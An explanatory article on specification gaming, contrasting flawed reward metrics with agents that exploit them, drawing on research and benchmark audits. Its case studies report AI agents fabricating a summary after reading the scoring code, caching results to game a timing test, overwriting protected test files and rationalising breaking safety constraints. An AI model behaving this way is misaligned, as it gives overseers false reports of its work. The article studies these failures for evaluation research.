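# Specification gaming from flawed reward metrics rather than adversarial optimisation

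## Rewards, metrics and intended goals

Developers of machine learning systems can rarely inspect every output, so they use a metric to judge whether a system has done its task. A metric is a quantity that a program can compute, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly or the number of software tests that a piece of code passes. A metric used to train a system is called a reward. Specification gaming usually means that a system scores well on such a measure without doing what its designers wanted. In the best-known cases, training led the system to a loophole. But a faulty measurement can also produce a high score when nothing has found or looked for a loophole.

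### Policies, goals and metrics

A policy is the rule that produces the behaviour being measured. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, defines it as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Lambert's first example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, say 65°F, and the possible actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to turn the heater on whenever the room is colder than 70°F. In a chatbot, the policy is a large neural network, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the network's reply.

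The intended goal is what the designer wants to happen. For a thermostat, that is presumably a comfortable room. The metric, or proxy, is the quantity that stands in for the goal, here a temperature reading inside a four-degree band. The metric is useful because it usually tracks the goal. If the sensor were next to a hot pipe, however, the reading would stay at 70°F and the reward at 1 while the people in the room were cold.

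When success is all or nothing, the intended result r\* equals 1 if the goal was achieved and 0 if it was not. The reward r is the number that the program actually computes. Designers would use r\* as the metric, but they rarely have it in a form that a program can read.

Developers use metrics to evaluate finished systems and to train systems still in development. In evaluation, people use the score to compare systems or decide whether to release one, and the model stays the same. In training, the score is used to update the model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, used the same kind of check for both purposes on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A program extracted the last number in the model's response and compared it with an answer key. The result served as a reward on 7,473 training problems and as a score on a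 separate set of test problems, where the smaller of two models improved from 84.3% to 87.6% over this stage of training. A fault in such a comparison would mislead people reading the test score, and in training it would alter the model.

### How a reward trains a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy takes an action in a given situation and receives a reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. The thermostat's policy starts out random, switching the heater on and off regardless of temperature. Over many trials, heating a cold room earns more reward than the alternatives, so it becomes the policy's usual response.

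The algorithm searches for the policy π that maximises E[r], the average reward over the behaviour that π produces (leaving aside refinements such as the discounting of later rewards). The intended goal r\* does not appear in this expression, so it can affect the policy only through r.

For a long time, the reward for training language models came from a second model, which learned to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of pairs of responses. *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that replaces this second model with a program called a verifier. The verifier gives a fixed reward if the response passes its check and nothing otherwise. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a key, or run the model's code on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls that the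 method's name was originally going to include "ground truth". That would have suited mathematics better than programming, where many different programs can be correct and a test can check any of them. By late 2026 Lambert was describing reinforcement learning as a "load-bearing component" of the training of frontier models.

A reward of 1 means little on its own. On an easy question it is routine, and on a hard one it marks an answer worth repeating. The training algorithm therefore needs an expected reward for comparison. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains another network to predict it, typically one about as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It has the policy answer the same question several times and takes the average reward of the group as the expectation. Each answer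 then receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Take a prompt from Lambert's book: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they add up to 77. The verifier pulls out the figure that the model has marked as its final answer and compares it with 77. Suppose that the policy produces these four answers:

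- It lists the eight primes, adds them and marks 77. The reward is 1.
- It lists the eight primes and adds them correctly, but writes the total as "seventy-seven". The verifier finds no figure, and the reward is 0.
- It forgets 19 and marks 58. The reward is 0.
- It leaves out 2 and 7 and counts 9 as a prime. By coincidence 3 + 5 + 9 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 is also 77, which it marks. The reward is 1.

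The average reward is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation. The two answers that end in 77 get an advantage of +1, and the other two get −1. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make text like the rewarded answers more likely and text like the others less likely. Limits on the size of each change prevent the policy from changing too much at once. The process then repeats with new questions. The company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

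How strongly training reinforces or discourages an answer depends on the rest of the group. If only one of the four answers had earned a reward, the average would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving the rewarded answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all four had earned the same reward, the model would have had no difference to learn from. Lambert reports that many developers therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

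### When the reward and the goal disagree

Suppose the designer of the prime-number exercise wants a model that can identify prime numbers and add them up. The four answers then cover every combination of reward and real success.

| Answer | Reward r | Real success r\* | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list, marks 77 | 1 | 1 | True positive |
| Correct list, total in words | 0 | 1 | False negative |
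| Forgets 19, marks 58 | 0 | 0 | True negative |
| Wrong list, marks 77 | 1 | 0 | False positive |

A false negative occurs when the verifier withholds reward from a success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5". A program that compares text may treat these equal numbers as different answers. A false positive occurs when the verifier rewards a failure. The term describes the verifier's mistake, while the resulting outcome, in which r = 1 and r\* = 0, is called a false success. That name applies whether the cause is luck, a behaviour the policy already had or a trick it learned in training.

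GRPO reinforced the wrong list as strongly as the right one, because both had a reward of 1. It also penalised the correct answer written in words as heavily as the incorrect sum. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Real verifiers vary widely in how often they err and in which direction.

The table would look different for a designer with another goal. Someone who needed only the number 77, and did not care how the model got there, would count the wrong list as a success and the verifier's reward for it as correct. Gupta and Joshi make the same observation about mathematical training in general. The reward is usually intended to reflect a correct final answer, but if it is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Judging whether a metric is faulty therefore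 requires a statement of its purpose as well as its code.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming*, a 2020 article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, gives the standard definition of the term: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The article's first example from AI research is a robot that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the robot was not touching it. Instead of performing the difficult task of stacking the blocks, the robot collected the reward by flipping the red block over so that its bottom face was on top.

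The original experiment shows how an error of this sort gets into a reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added smaller rewards for progress, with 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the finished stack. To measure grasping, they checked whether the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, assuming it could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

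The flipping appeared while Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards. They attribute it to a grasping reward that measured from the wrong reference point on the brick. With another version of the rewards, the arm did not stack the bricks at all, because stacking would have cut off the grasping reward before the arm received the stacking reward. The learning method was sound, as the final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. This fits the view of Krakovna and colleagues, who blame such behaviour on a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that someone who is only testing algorithms may welcome it as evidence that the algorithm is good at finding reward.

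In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) traced specification gaming to imperfect measures. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. Its designers want a clean office, but the robot sees only part of it through its camera, so they might reward the robot for seeing few messes. It could then earn the reward by closing its eyes. Amodei and colleagues list several other causes, including Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They argue that wrong objectives come from general causes like these, not simply from incompetent designers.

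A score can be wrong even when the agent has not gamed it. In the Lego and cleaning examples, the robot makes the score wrong by turning the block over or shutting its eyes. Most discussion of specification gaming concerns agents that have learned to exploit a loophole, but the 2020 definition requires only that the behaviour meet the specification and miss the intended outcome. Suppose the cleaning robot's camera has fogged over. The robot cleans as before, misses the same dirt it would have missed with its eyes shut, and earns the same reward. The model that took 9 for a prime did not exploit anything either. It made two mistakes that happened to cancel out, and the verifier could not detect them.

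## How a metric's fault differs from an agent's exploit

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by the specification and the outcome, not by how the behaviour came about. A policy can satisfy the specification without achieving the intended outcome, even if it never searched for a loophole and training didn't select the behaviour for its reward. The cleaning robot with the fogged camera is one example. Exploitation is behaviour that produces more false success because the metric rewards it, so specification gaming can occur without exploitation.

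### An empty summary with full marks

A more recent definition, from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), also leaves the cause of the behaviour open. It counts an action as specification gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation, and an observer can check both conditions without knowing why the model acted as it did.

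A real case is needed to show whether a policy can meet such a definition without any search or selection. One comes from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long, realistic tasks for AI agents. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a useful summary of a book chapter. The agent opened the chapter file, read it and stopped without writing a summary. The benchmark's own validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring program still gave it full marks.

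In the notation used earlier, r was 1 and r\* was 0. The agent did not look for a weakness in the scoring program or do anything to influence it. When Shao and colleagues rescored the run so that an invalid submission could not earn credit, the score fell to 0.

A single run shows that this can happen, but not that it happens often. Shao and colleagues found the case among WildClawBench runs they had selected as suspicious. In the parts of their audit with complete records, 352 runs had misleading scores. Only six involved a fault in the evaluation pipeline, and that category also includes faults an agent exploited. In most of the others, the agent had found an answer that was already available.

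### Expose, exploit, mislead

Shao and colleagues built their audit around what they call protocol validity, the idea that a benchmark score supports a claim about a capability only if the evaluation makes that capability necessary for success. The protocol is the whole process from task to score, including the files an agent can open, the tools it can use, the feedback it receives and the program that assigns the marks. A benchmark with good questions and a sensible scoring rule can still be invalid if the answers are in a folder the agent can read.

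Their framework describes a typical failure in three steps:

- **Expose.** The protocol makes information or control available that can raise the score without the intended capability.
- **Exploit.** The agent uses what the protocol has exposed.
- **Mislead.** The reported score overstates the intended capability.

Where a fair comparison is available, G = S(exploit) − S(intended) measures the damage, where S(exploit) is the score obtained through the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it. For the empty summary, G was 1.00, the largest value possible on a scale from 0 to 1.

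The empty-summary case has no middle step, because the agent did not use anything. Shao and colleagues account for this by recording the agent's conduct on a separate scale, which they call engagement.

| Engagement | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent did not use the fault, or the scoring program produced the false score by itself | An empty summary receives full marks |
| Passive | Revealing information reached the agent without being sought, and affected the result | A search for background material happens to turn up the answer |
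| Active | The agent deliberately used the shortcut | The agent submits a published solution to a problem meant to test its ability to search for one |
| Engineered | The agent built a mechanism around the fault | The agent writes code to reconstruct the random numbers behind a test |

Engagement does not determine whether a score is misleading. If an agent deliberately opens a file of hidden answers but does not use it in its submission, Shao and colleagues would record active engagement and an honest score. In another of their cases, the task was to write a fast program for combining two tables of data. The agent could read the expected results, and returning them directly would have taken almost no time, but it wrote a genuine program. The score was therefore sound despite a serious fault in the protocol.

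*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks for agents, also separates conduct from results. A language model gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, which includes looking for solution files even when this has no effect. A score of at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, and the exploit is successful if it also earns the reward. All three counts require suspicious behaviour, so none would include an agent that innocently received full marks for an empty file.

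The distinction affects what a designer should repair. When agents have built shortcuts, Shao and colleagues recommend isolating test materials more strongly or making test data less predictable. When agents have not engaged with the task, they recommend checking the scoring program. A designer who read the WildClawBench result as cheating might spend weeks restricting the agent's access to files, and empty submissions would still earn full marks.

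### Does "gaming" require a player?

One objection is that the argument stretches the word "gaming", which suggests a player, and an agent that stops halfway through a task is hardly playing. Krakovna and colleagues themselves often write of agents "exploiting a loophole", and one of their everyday examples is a student who copies homework instead of learning the material.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines specification gaming by what the agent does. It treats the term as a synonym for reward hacking, which occurs when an agent "discovers an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", and divides it into two overlapping categories. In one, the reward itself is flawed. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent avoids the challenge by exploiting a bug or a missing constraint in the environment. An example of a flawed reward comes from a 2021 competition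 to play NetHack, a game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon. Success is so rare that designers usually train agents on the game's score instead, which includes points for killing monsters. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

The empty summary is not reward hacking under this definition, because the agent discovered nothing. The definition suits the survey, which collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. A scoring program that gives marks to an empty file might also surprise its designers, but that would not be evidence of AI creativity.

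Usage varies elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats specification gaming as the general failure and uses "reward hacking" to emphasise exploiting a reward or an evaluation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers restrict "reward hacking" to what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation. The 2020 article, which Krakovna co-wrote, as she did the 2026 survey, opens with a case without a schemer, in which King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold and his food does too.

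The objection is therefore mostly about words. Someone who wants to keep "gaming" for agents that find loopholes can call the empty summary a false success without changing the facts about the run. Dharna and colleagues make a more useful point, that an agent can discover an exploit without intending to. They observe that the NetHack agents did not know their behaviour was undesirable and were maximising the feedback they received. Exploitation in this sense requires a reward that makes the behaviour more common, but not awareness or bad faith.

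### Does blaming the metric excuse the agent?

Another worry is moral or practical. If the fault lies in the metric, developers might conclude that nothing is wrong with the model.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models several text files, each supposed to contain a task, and told them that a program would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format. One file, which should have contained an article to summarise, was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the scoring program and invented a summary of the nonexistent article. As with the empty summary in WildClawBench, the scoring program gave credit without checking that the summary was real, but the WildClawBench agent had merely stopped, whereas Claude fabricated its work.

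A flawed metric doesn't fully explain gaming, because models given the same flawed task behave differently. Across eight settings, from sales records to programming, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the most gaming in Grok 4 and the least in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, all models from 2025. When they told the models not to use the particular exploit each setting offered, but left the metric unchanged, gaming became less common in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started at a low rate. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting, where models could meet a quota by recording invalid sales, but the instruction helped much less in the programming settings.

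Agents can also misbehave when the metric is correct. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that break safety constraints under pressure even though the designers have specified the objective and the constraints correctly. The agents recognise the constraints and then construct justifications for ignoring them. Repairing the reward would not solve this problem. Investigators therefore have to examine the metric and the agent's conduct separately, and they may find fault with both, one or neither.

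### If every reward is optimised

The most serious objection to distinguishing a faulty metric from an exploit is that the distinction may have no practical meaning once a model is trained on the metric. When a metric becomes a reward, training reinforces any behaviour that earns it, so every false success in a trained model might seem to be a product of optimisation.

The objection does not apply to metrics that developers use only for evaluation. The WildClawBench score, for example, was not used to train the agent it scored. During training, optimisation does act on every error in the reward, but it did not necessarily produce every mistake that earns credit. The model may have made the same mistakes, and received credit for them, before its first update.

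Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each with one from before and one from after a stage of reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason at length. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were one such pair. In every pair, the later model gamed specifications more often, at a rate 32% to 170% higher than the earlier model's. But the earlier models already gamed specifications, at about 37% to 76% of the later models' rates.

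These proportions are only a rough guide to what reinforcement learning added. The earlier models had already been through other kinds of training, and in the pair with the smallest increase, the earlier model had learned by imitating two reasoning models, one of them R1. Developers had not trained the models on the eight settings, so the increase reflects habits carried over from other tasks. Part of the increase may also come from greater competence, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to game them. Even so, the comparison shows that a trained model's gaming rate includes both gaming that was present before the training and gaming that the training added.

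### Hackability

In a theoretical paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe the danger in a metric by asking whether improving a policy according to one reward could make it worse according to another. They assume nothing about how training moves from one policy to the next, because training is often unpredictable and rarely finds the best possible policy.

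Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the first reward function, and J₂(π) the corresponding figure under the second. The two functions are hackable, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The two rewards rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders. If the first reward is a proxy and the second is the true goal, then moving from π to π′ raises the score but makes the real outcome worse. Hackability is a property of the two reward functions together, and it exists whether or not anyone has trained an agent.

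Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's total is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. The owner gives the robot a simplified set of values.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
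| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

In the second row, the proxy gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The true values are 1 and 2, so the proxy reverses the order. In the last row, the proxy gives 2 for the attic and bedroom and 1 for the kitchen, but the true totals are 2.5 and 3. The other two rows contain no reversal. In the first, the proxy omits the kitchen, but the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

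That safety depends on the robot making a definite choice about each room. Suppose it can also act at random. With the values in the first row, a robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when the policies include all random mixtures of actions, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

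The exception for constant rewards shows that an unhackable metric can still produce false successes, because hackability depends on how the metric ranks policies, not on whether it gives credit to failures. A scoring program that passes every submission ranks all policies equally. It never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so by the definition it is unhackable for any goal. An agent cannot exploit it either, since no behaviour earns more than any other. Yet if 30% of the submissions are real successes, the other 70% are failures that the program counts as successes.

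A metric can also be faulty without an agent exploiting it. Skalse and colleagues stress that hacking is far from guaranteed even when a pair of rewards is hackable, because training may never reach the policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would have a low proxy reward and a high true one but is not a realistic worry.

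Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition too restrictive for practical use because almost every real proxy is hackable under it. They start instead from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the metric. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as humans do. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

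The comparison with a base policy is useful because it gives "worse" a reference point, but it is based on the overall outcome, which can improve even as false successes increase. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, a model has 20 real successes and 10 false ones before training, and 50 real and 30 false afterwards. The true reward has risen, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, although false successes have tripled.

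### Four tests

A simple piece of accounting, which is this reference's own and not a standard formula, keeps track of that number directly. Let F be the rate of false success, as a share of all attempts. Then

F(trained) = F(untrained) + the change.

"Untrained" means the policy has not been trained on this metric, though it may have had other training. F(untrained) is the inherited false success. In the example above, F rose by 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, so a third of the later rate was inherited.

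The change in F can mislead, because F is the product of how often the policy fails and the share of its failures that the metric rewards. Suppose an untrained policy fails in 80 of 100 attempts and the metric rewards a quarter of those failures, so F is 20%. If training reduces the failures to 40 and the metric still rewards a quarter of them, F drops to 10%, although the metric is as faulty as before. If training also shifts the failures towards kinds that the metric cannot detect, so that it rewards half of them, F stays at 20%, even though the policy has learned which failures earn credit.

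Four tests follow from the formula:

1. **Score a policy that does nothing.** Submit a blank answer or an empty file. If doing nothing is not a correct response to the task, any credit is a false success that no strategy produced.
2. **Score a policy that never saw the metric.** This could be the model before training, an older method or a person doing the task for its own sake. Its false successes give an estimate of F(untrained).
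3. **See whether false success grows during training.** This requires an independent check of r\* on a sample of attempts. The share of failures that earn a reward matters as well as the total.
4. **Repair the metric and rescore.** Credit that disappears depended on the fault. If the fault is in the scoring program, saved outputs are enough. If it is in the task or its data, the policy has to run again.

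If wrong answers that pass become more common during training, that alone does not prove that the metric caused the increase. The model may have become better at producing finished answers of every kind, including wrong ones. A stronger test is to train a second copy of the model in the same way on a repaired metric and compare the two. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation failures in language models, similarly argues that a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism among the types of proxy failure under Goodhart's law.

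Comparing two versions of a task can also remove ordinary mistakes from the count. In one setting designed by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service model had to end each conversation by sending a link where the customer could rate it. Because a model might forget the link by mistake, the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link with hostile customers than with friendly ones, and counted only that excess as gaming.

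### Applying the tests

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

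For these tests, r = 1 means a score above the human average and r\* = 1 means a finished race. A boat that sits still hits no targets, so doing nothing earns no credit. People trying to win pick up points along the way, which is presumably why the score looked like a reasonable measure, and there is little reason to expect many false successes from them. Random steering would hardly ever produce the precisely timed loop, which persisted because each circuit earned more points. If the designers rewarded only finishing the race, the loop would earn nothing. OpenAI did not publish figures for each test, but its account points clearly to exploitation.

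The metric was at fault as well. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been laid out a little differently or the course had no lagoon. This fits the definition of hackability, which applies to a pair of rewards in a particular environment.

A timing test described by Shao and colleagues is harder to judge. The agent had to write a fast routine for balancing work between the parts of a neural network. The benchmark ran the program three times to warm it up, then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's program stored its results during the warm-up and only looked them up in the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds, far less than any real solution would need.

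A blank program would not reveal this fault if the benchmark also checks that the output is correct. Whether the agent exploited the test can't be determined from the code either. Storing results to reuse them is a standard programming technique, and a programmer who had never seen the timing procedure might include it because real inputs often repeat. That program would get the same meaningless time, and its false success would be inherited. Shao and colleagues classify the agent's false success as engineered because the agent built the store of results around the warm-up.

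Another benchmark in their audit had almost the same weakness. It timed a sorting program five times on identical copies of 50 million numbers, but the agent wrote a genuine sorting program. So an agent built a shortcut to exploit this kind of fault in one run but did not exploit it in another. Using new inputs for each timed run would fix both benchmarks, because stored answers would be useless and a genuine program would be about as fast as before.

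The last case comes from causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables cause which others. The direction of an effect is often hard to determine, since records may show that rain and wet pavements go together without showing which causes which. In a test that Shao and colleagues examined, the program that generated the data listed its variables with every cause before its effects. An agent wrote a method that considered only earlier variables as possible causes of later ones. This gave it the directions without having to infer them from the data, and its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639.

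The method looks like a typical exploit, and Shao and colleagues describe engagement as active when an agent deliberately uses the order this way. But methods with no exposure to the benchmark also benefit from causal order. Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, studied a standard method called hill-climbing. It starts with no causal arrows and makes one change at a time, choosing the addition, removal or reversal that most improves the fit to the data. The first arrow always fits equally well in both directions, and so do many later ones. The software breaks these ties by column order.

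Kitson and Constantinou tested the effect on data from 16 networks with known structure. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the arrows found match the real ones. Moving the columns from alphabetical to causal order raised the average F1 by 0.215, more than the 0.161 gained from a hundredfold increase in data. Moving from the worst order, in which effects come before their causes, to the causal order raised the average by 0.412.

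Hill-climbing dates from the 1990s, and nobody chose it to take advantage of this benchmark. If its software breaks ties in favour of earlier columns, it will still receive credit for causal directions that it did not infer. Some of the agent's false success on such a test is therefore likely to be inherited from standard methods. The figures do not show how much, because the two studies used different data and measures, so 0.215 should not be subtracted from the agent's gain of 0.621. A proper test would run the agent's method and a standard one on the same data with the columns in their original order and then shuffled. Any drop in the standard method's score would estimate the inherited part, and any further drop in the agent's score would estimate what its strategy added. *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* (2025) states that column order is arbitrary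 and ideally should have no effect, but that researchers rarely check whether it does.

### Three kinds of flaw

The faults behind false success fall into three broad kinds, which can overlap. A miscalibrated metric has thresholds, tests or a scale that give credit out of proportion to the intended goal, as when an empty file earns full marks. A circular metric judges correctness by a standard that depends on the output or judgement it is meant to check. A "pre-labelled" metric (this report's own term) relies on an answer or label that was fixed or available before the behaviour took place, like the causal directions in the ordered columns.

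## Miscalibrated metrics

A miscalibrated metric may pass too many failures, reject too many successes, or score a wild guess at least as high as "I don't know". The error in a system's score depends on how often the metric misjudges successes and failures, and on how often the system actually succeeds.

### From error rates to a pass rate

Let s be the true success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the intended goal. The verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes. Successes make up a share s of all attempts and contribute TPR·s to the passes. Failures make up the remaining 1 − s and contribute FPR·(1 − s). The observed pass rate q is therefore

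q = TPR·s + FPR·(1 − s).

Suppose an agent completes 20% of its tasks, and the verifier passes 95% of successes and 30% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, the verifier passes 190 of the 200 successes and 240 of the 800 failures. The agent scores 43%, more than twice its true rate, and 240 of its 430 passes (56%) are failures.

Rearranging the formula gives q = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·s. The difference TPR − FPR is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. Here J is 0.65. An agent that never succeeds scores 30%, and each point of real improvement adds only 0.65 points to the score. If the agent's true rate rises from 20% to 30%, its score rises from 43% to 49.5%, which overstates its success rate but understates its 10-point gain as 6.5 points.

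An agent with a high enough true success rate would get a score that is too low. False passes and false rejections cancel out when that rate, s, equals FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 86% in this example. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would score 92%.

Solving for s recovers the true rate from the score:

s = (q − FPR) ÷ J.

With q at 43%, this gives 13 ÷ 0.65, or 20%. The correction is accurate only if the error rates are. If the verifier passed 25% of failures instead of 30%, the same score would imply a true rate of 26%. The formula also needs the right error rates for each agent. Suppose a second agent succeeds 30% of the time but makes more obvious mistakes, so that only 15% of its failures pass. It scores 39% and ranks below the first agent, although it completes 50% more tasks.

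### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked well-known AI agent benchmarks for errors of this kind. They collected 17 benchmarks, mostly ones leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, and examined ten in detail. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability, or could not pass despite having it. Seven had scoring methods that did not reliably show whether the agent had completed the task. The developers of eight had not acknowledged the weaknesses.

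The clearest case is τ-bench (tau-bench), which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Some customers make impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket, apply the rules and refuse. The scoring program compares the final state of the booking database with the correct one, and for some tasks it also looks for certain text in the agent's replies. An impossible request should leave the database unchanged, so an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35% on the airline tasks.

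Another trivial agent, which copied the whole database into its reply, scored 40% and 9.6% because a few tasks required only a short piece of text, such as "4", somewhere in the answer. Repeating the test would not expose either agent. The benchmark also measures consistency, meaning how often an agent passes the same task several times in a row. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each attempt passes three in a row only 42% of the time, whereas the do-nothing agent scores 38% regardless of the number of attempts.

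An agent could reach 38% without reading any messages, so a total of 35% is poor evidence of skill in customer service. This does not mean that the GPT-4o agent's score was 38 points too high, because some of its passes on impossible requests may have been proper refusals.

KernelBench is a benchmark for writing GPU kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. It compares each kernel's output with that of a reference program on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the inputs varied in value but not in shape or arrangement in memory. For some tasks, even changing the values barely affected the correct output. For example, one function subtracts 2 from a number and replaces any negative result with zero, so a program that always returns zero passes if every test input is below 2.

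To estimate the effect of the flawed tests, they sampled three kernels for each basic task and had a language model look for faults and write further tests. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on a large set of kernels from an earlier project. The original tests had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. One faulty kernel read uninitialized memory whenever it ran with more threads than numbers to process. This is an ordinary programming bug and does not suggest an attempt to fool the tests.

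OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, scored agents too low instead. Many of its tasks for the Chrome browser use live websites, and the scoring program finds the relevant part of a page by labels in the page's code. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 points. The broken tasks were also 28% of the Chrome tasks, so the estimate implies that the agent would otherwise have passed nearly all of them.

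Some other errors were smaller. WebArena, a test of web browsing, overstated performance by 1.4 to 5.2 points. One task was to find how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. An agent gave times that added up to 53 minutes, and a language model acting as judge accepted them.

In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair faults reported by users of real software, and tests check each repair. One task concerned missing values in Seaborn, a plotting library. The test data lacked horizontal and vertical values in the same rows, so a repair passed even though it deleted missing values from each list separately. That repair would pair the wrong values if the gaps fell in different rows. Citing earlier work, Zhu and colleagues report that wrong repairs passed in about 5% of the benchmark's tasks, and that 24% of the top 50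 places on its leaderboard were incorrect as a result. A small error rate can change many rankings when scores are close.

The most extreme figure in the audit, a score of 100% on SWE-Lancer without completing any tasks, differs from the others because it required an agent to find the test files in a protected archive and overwrite them. The other faults gave credit to agents that did nothing, printed everything or made ordinary mistakes. These findings describe the benchmarks in early 2025, and their maintainers may have fixed them since.

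### What decides the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. A program that compares answers with a key usually errs by rejecting correct answers, because they can take many forms and the programmer has to anticipate them. In one of the studies they surveyed, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that such programs accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions.

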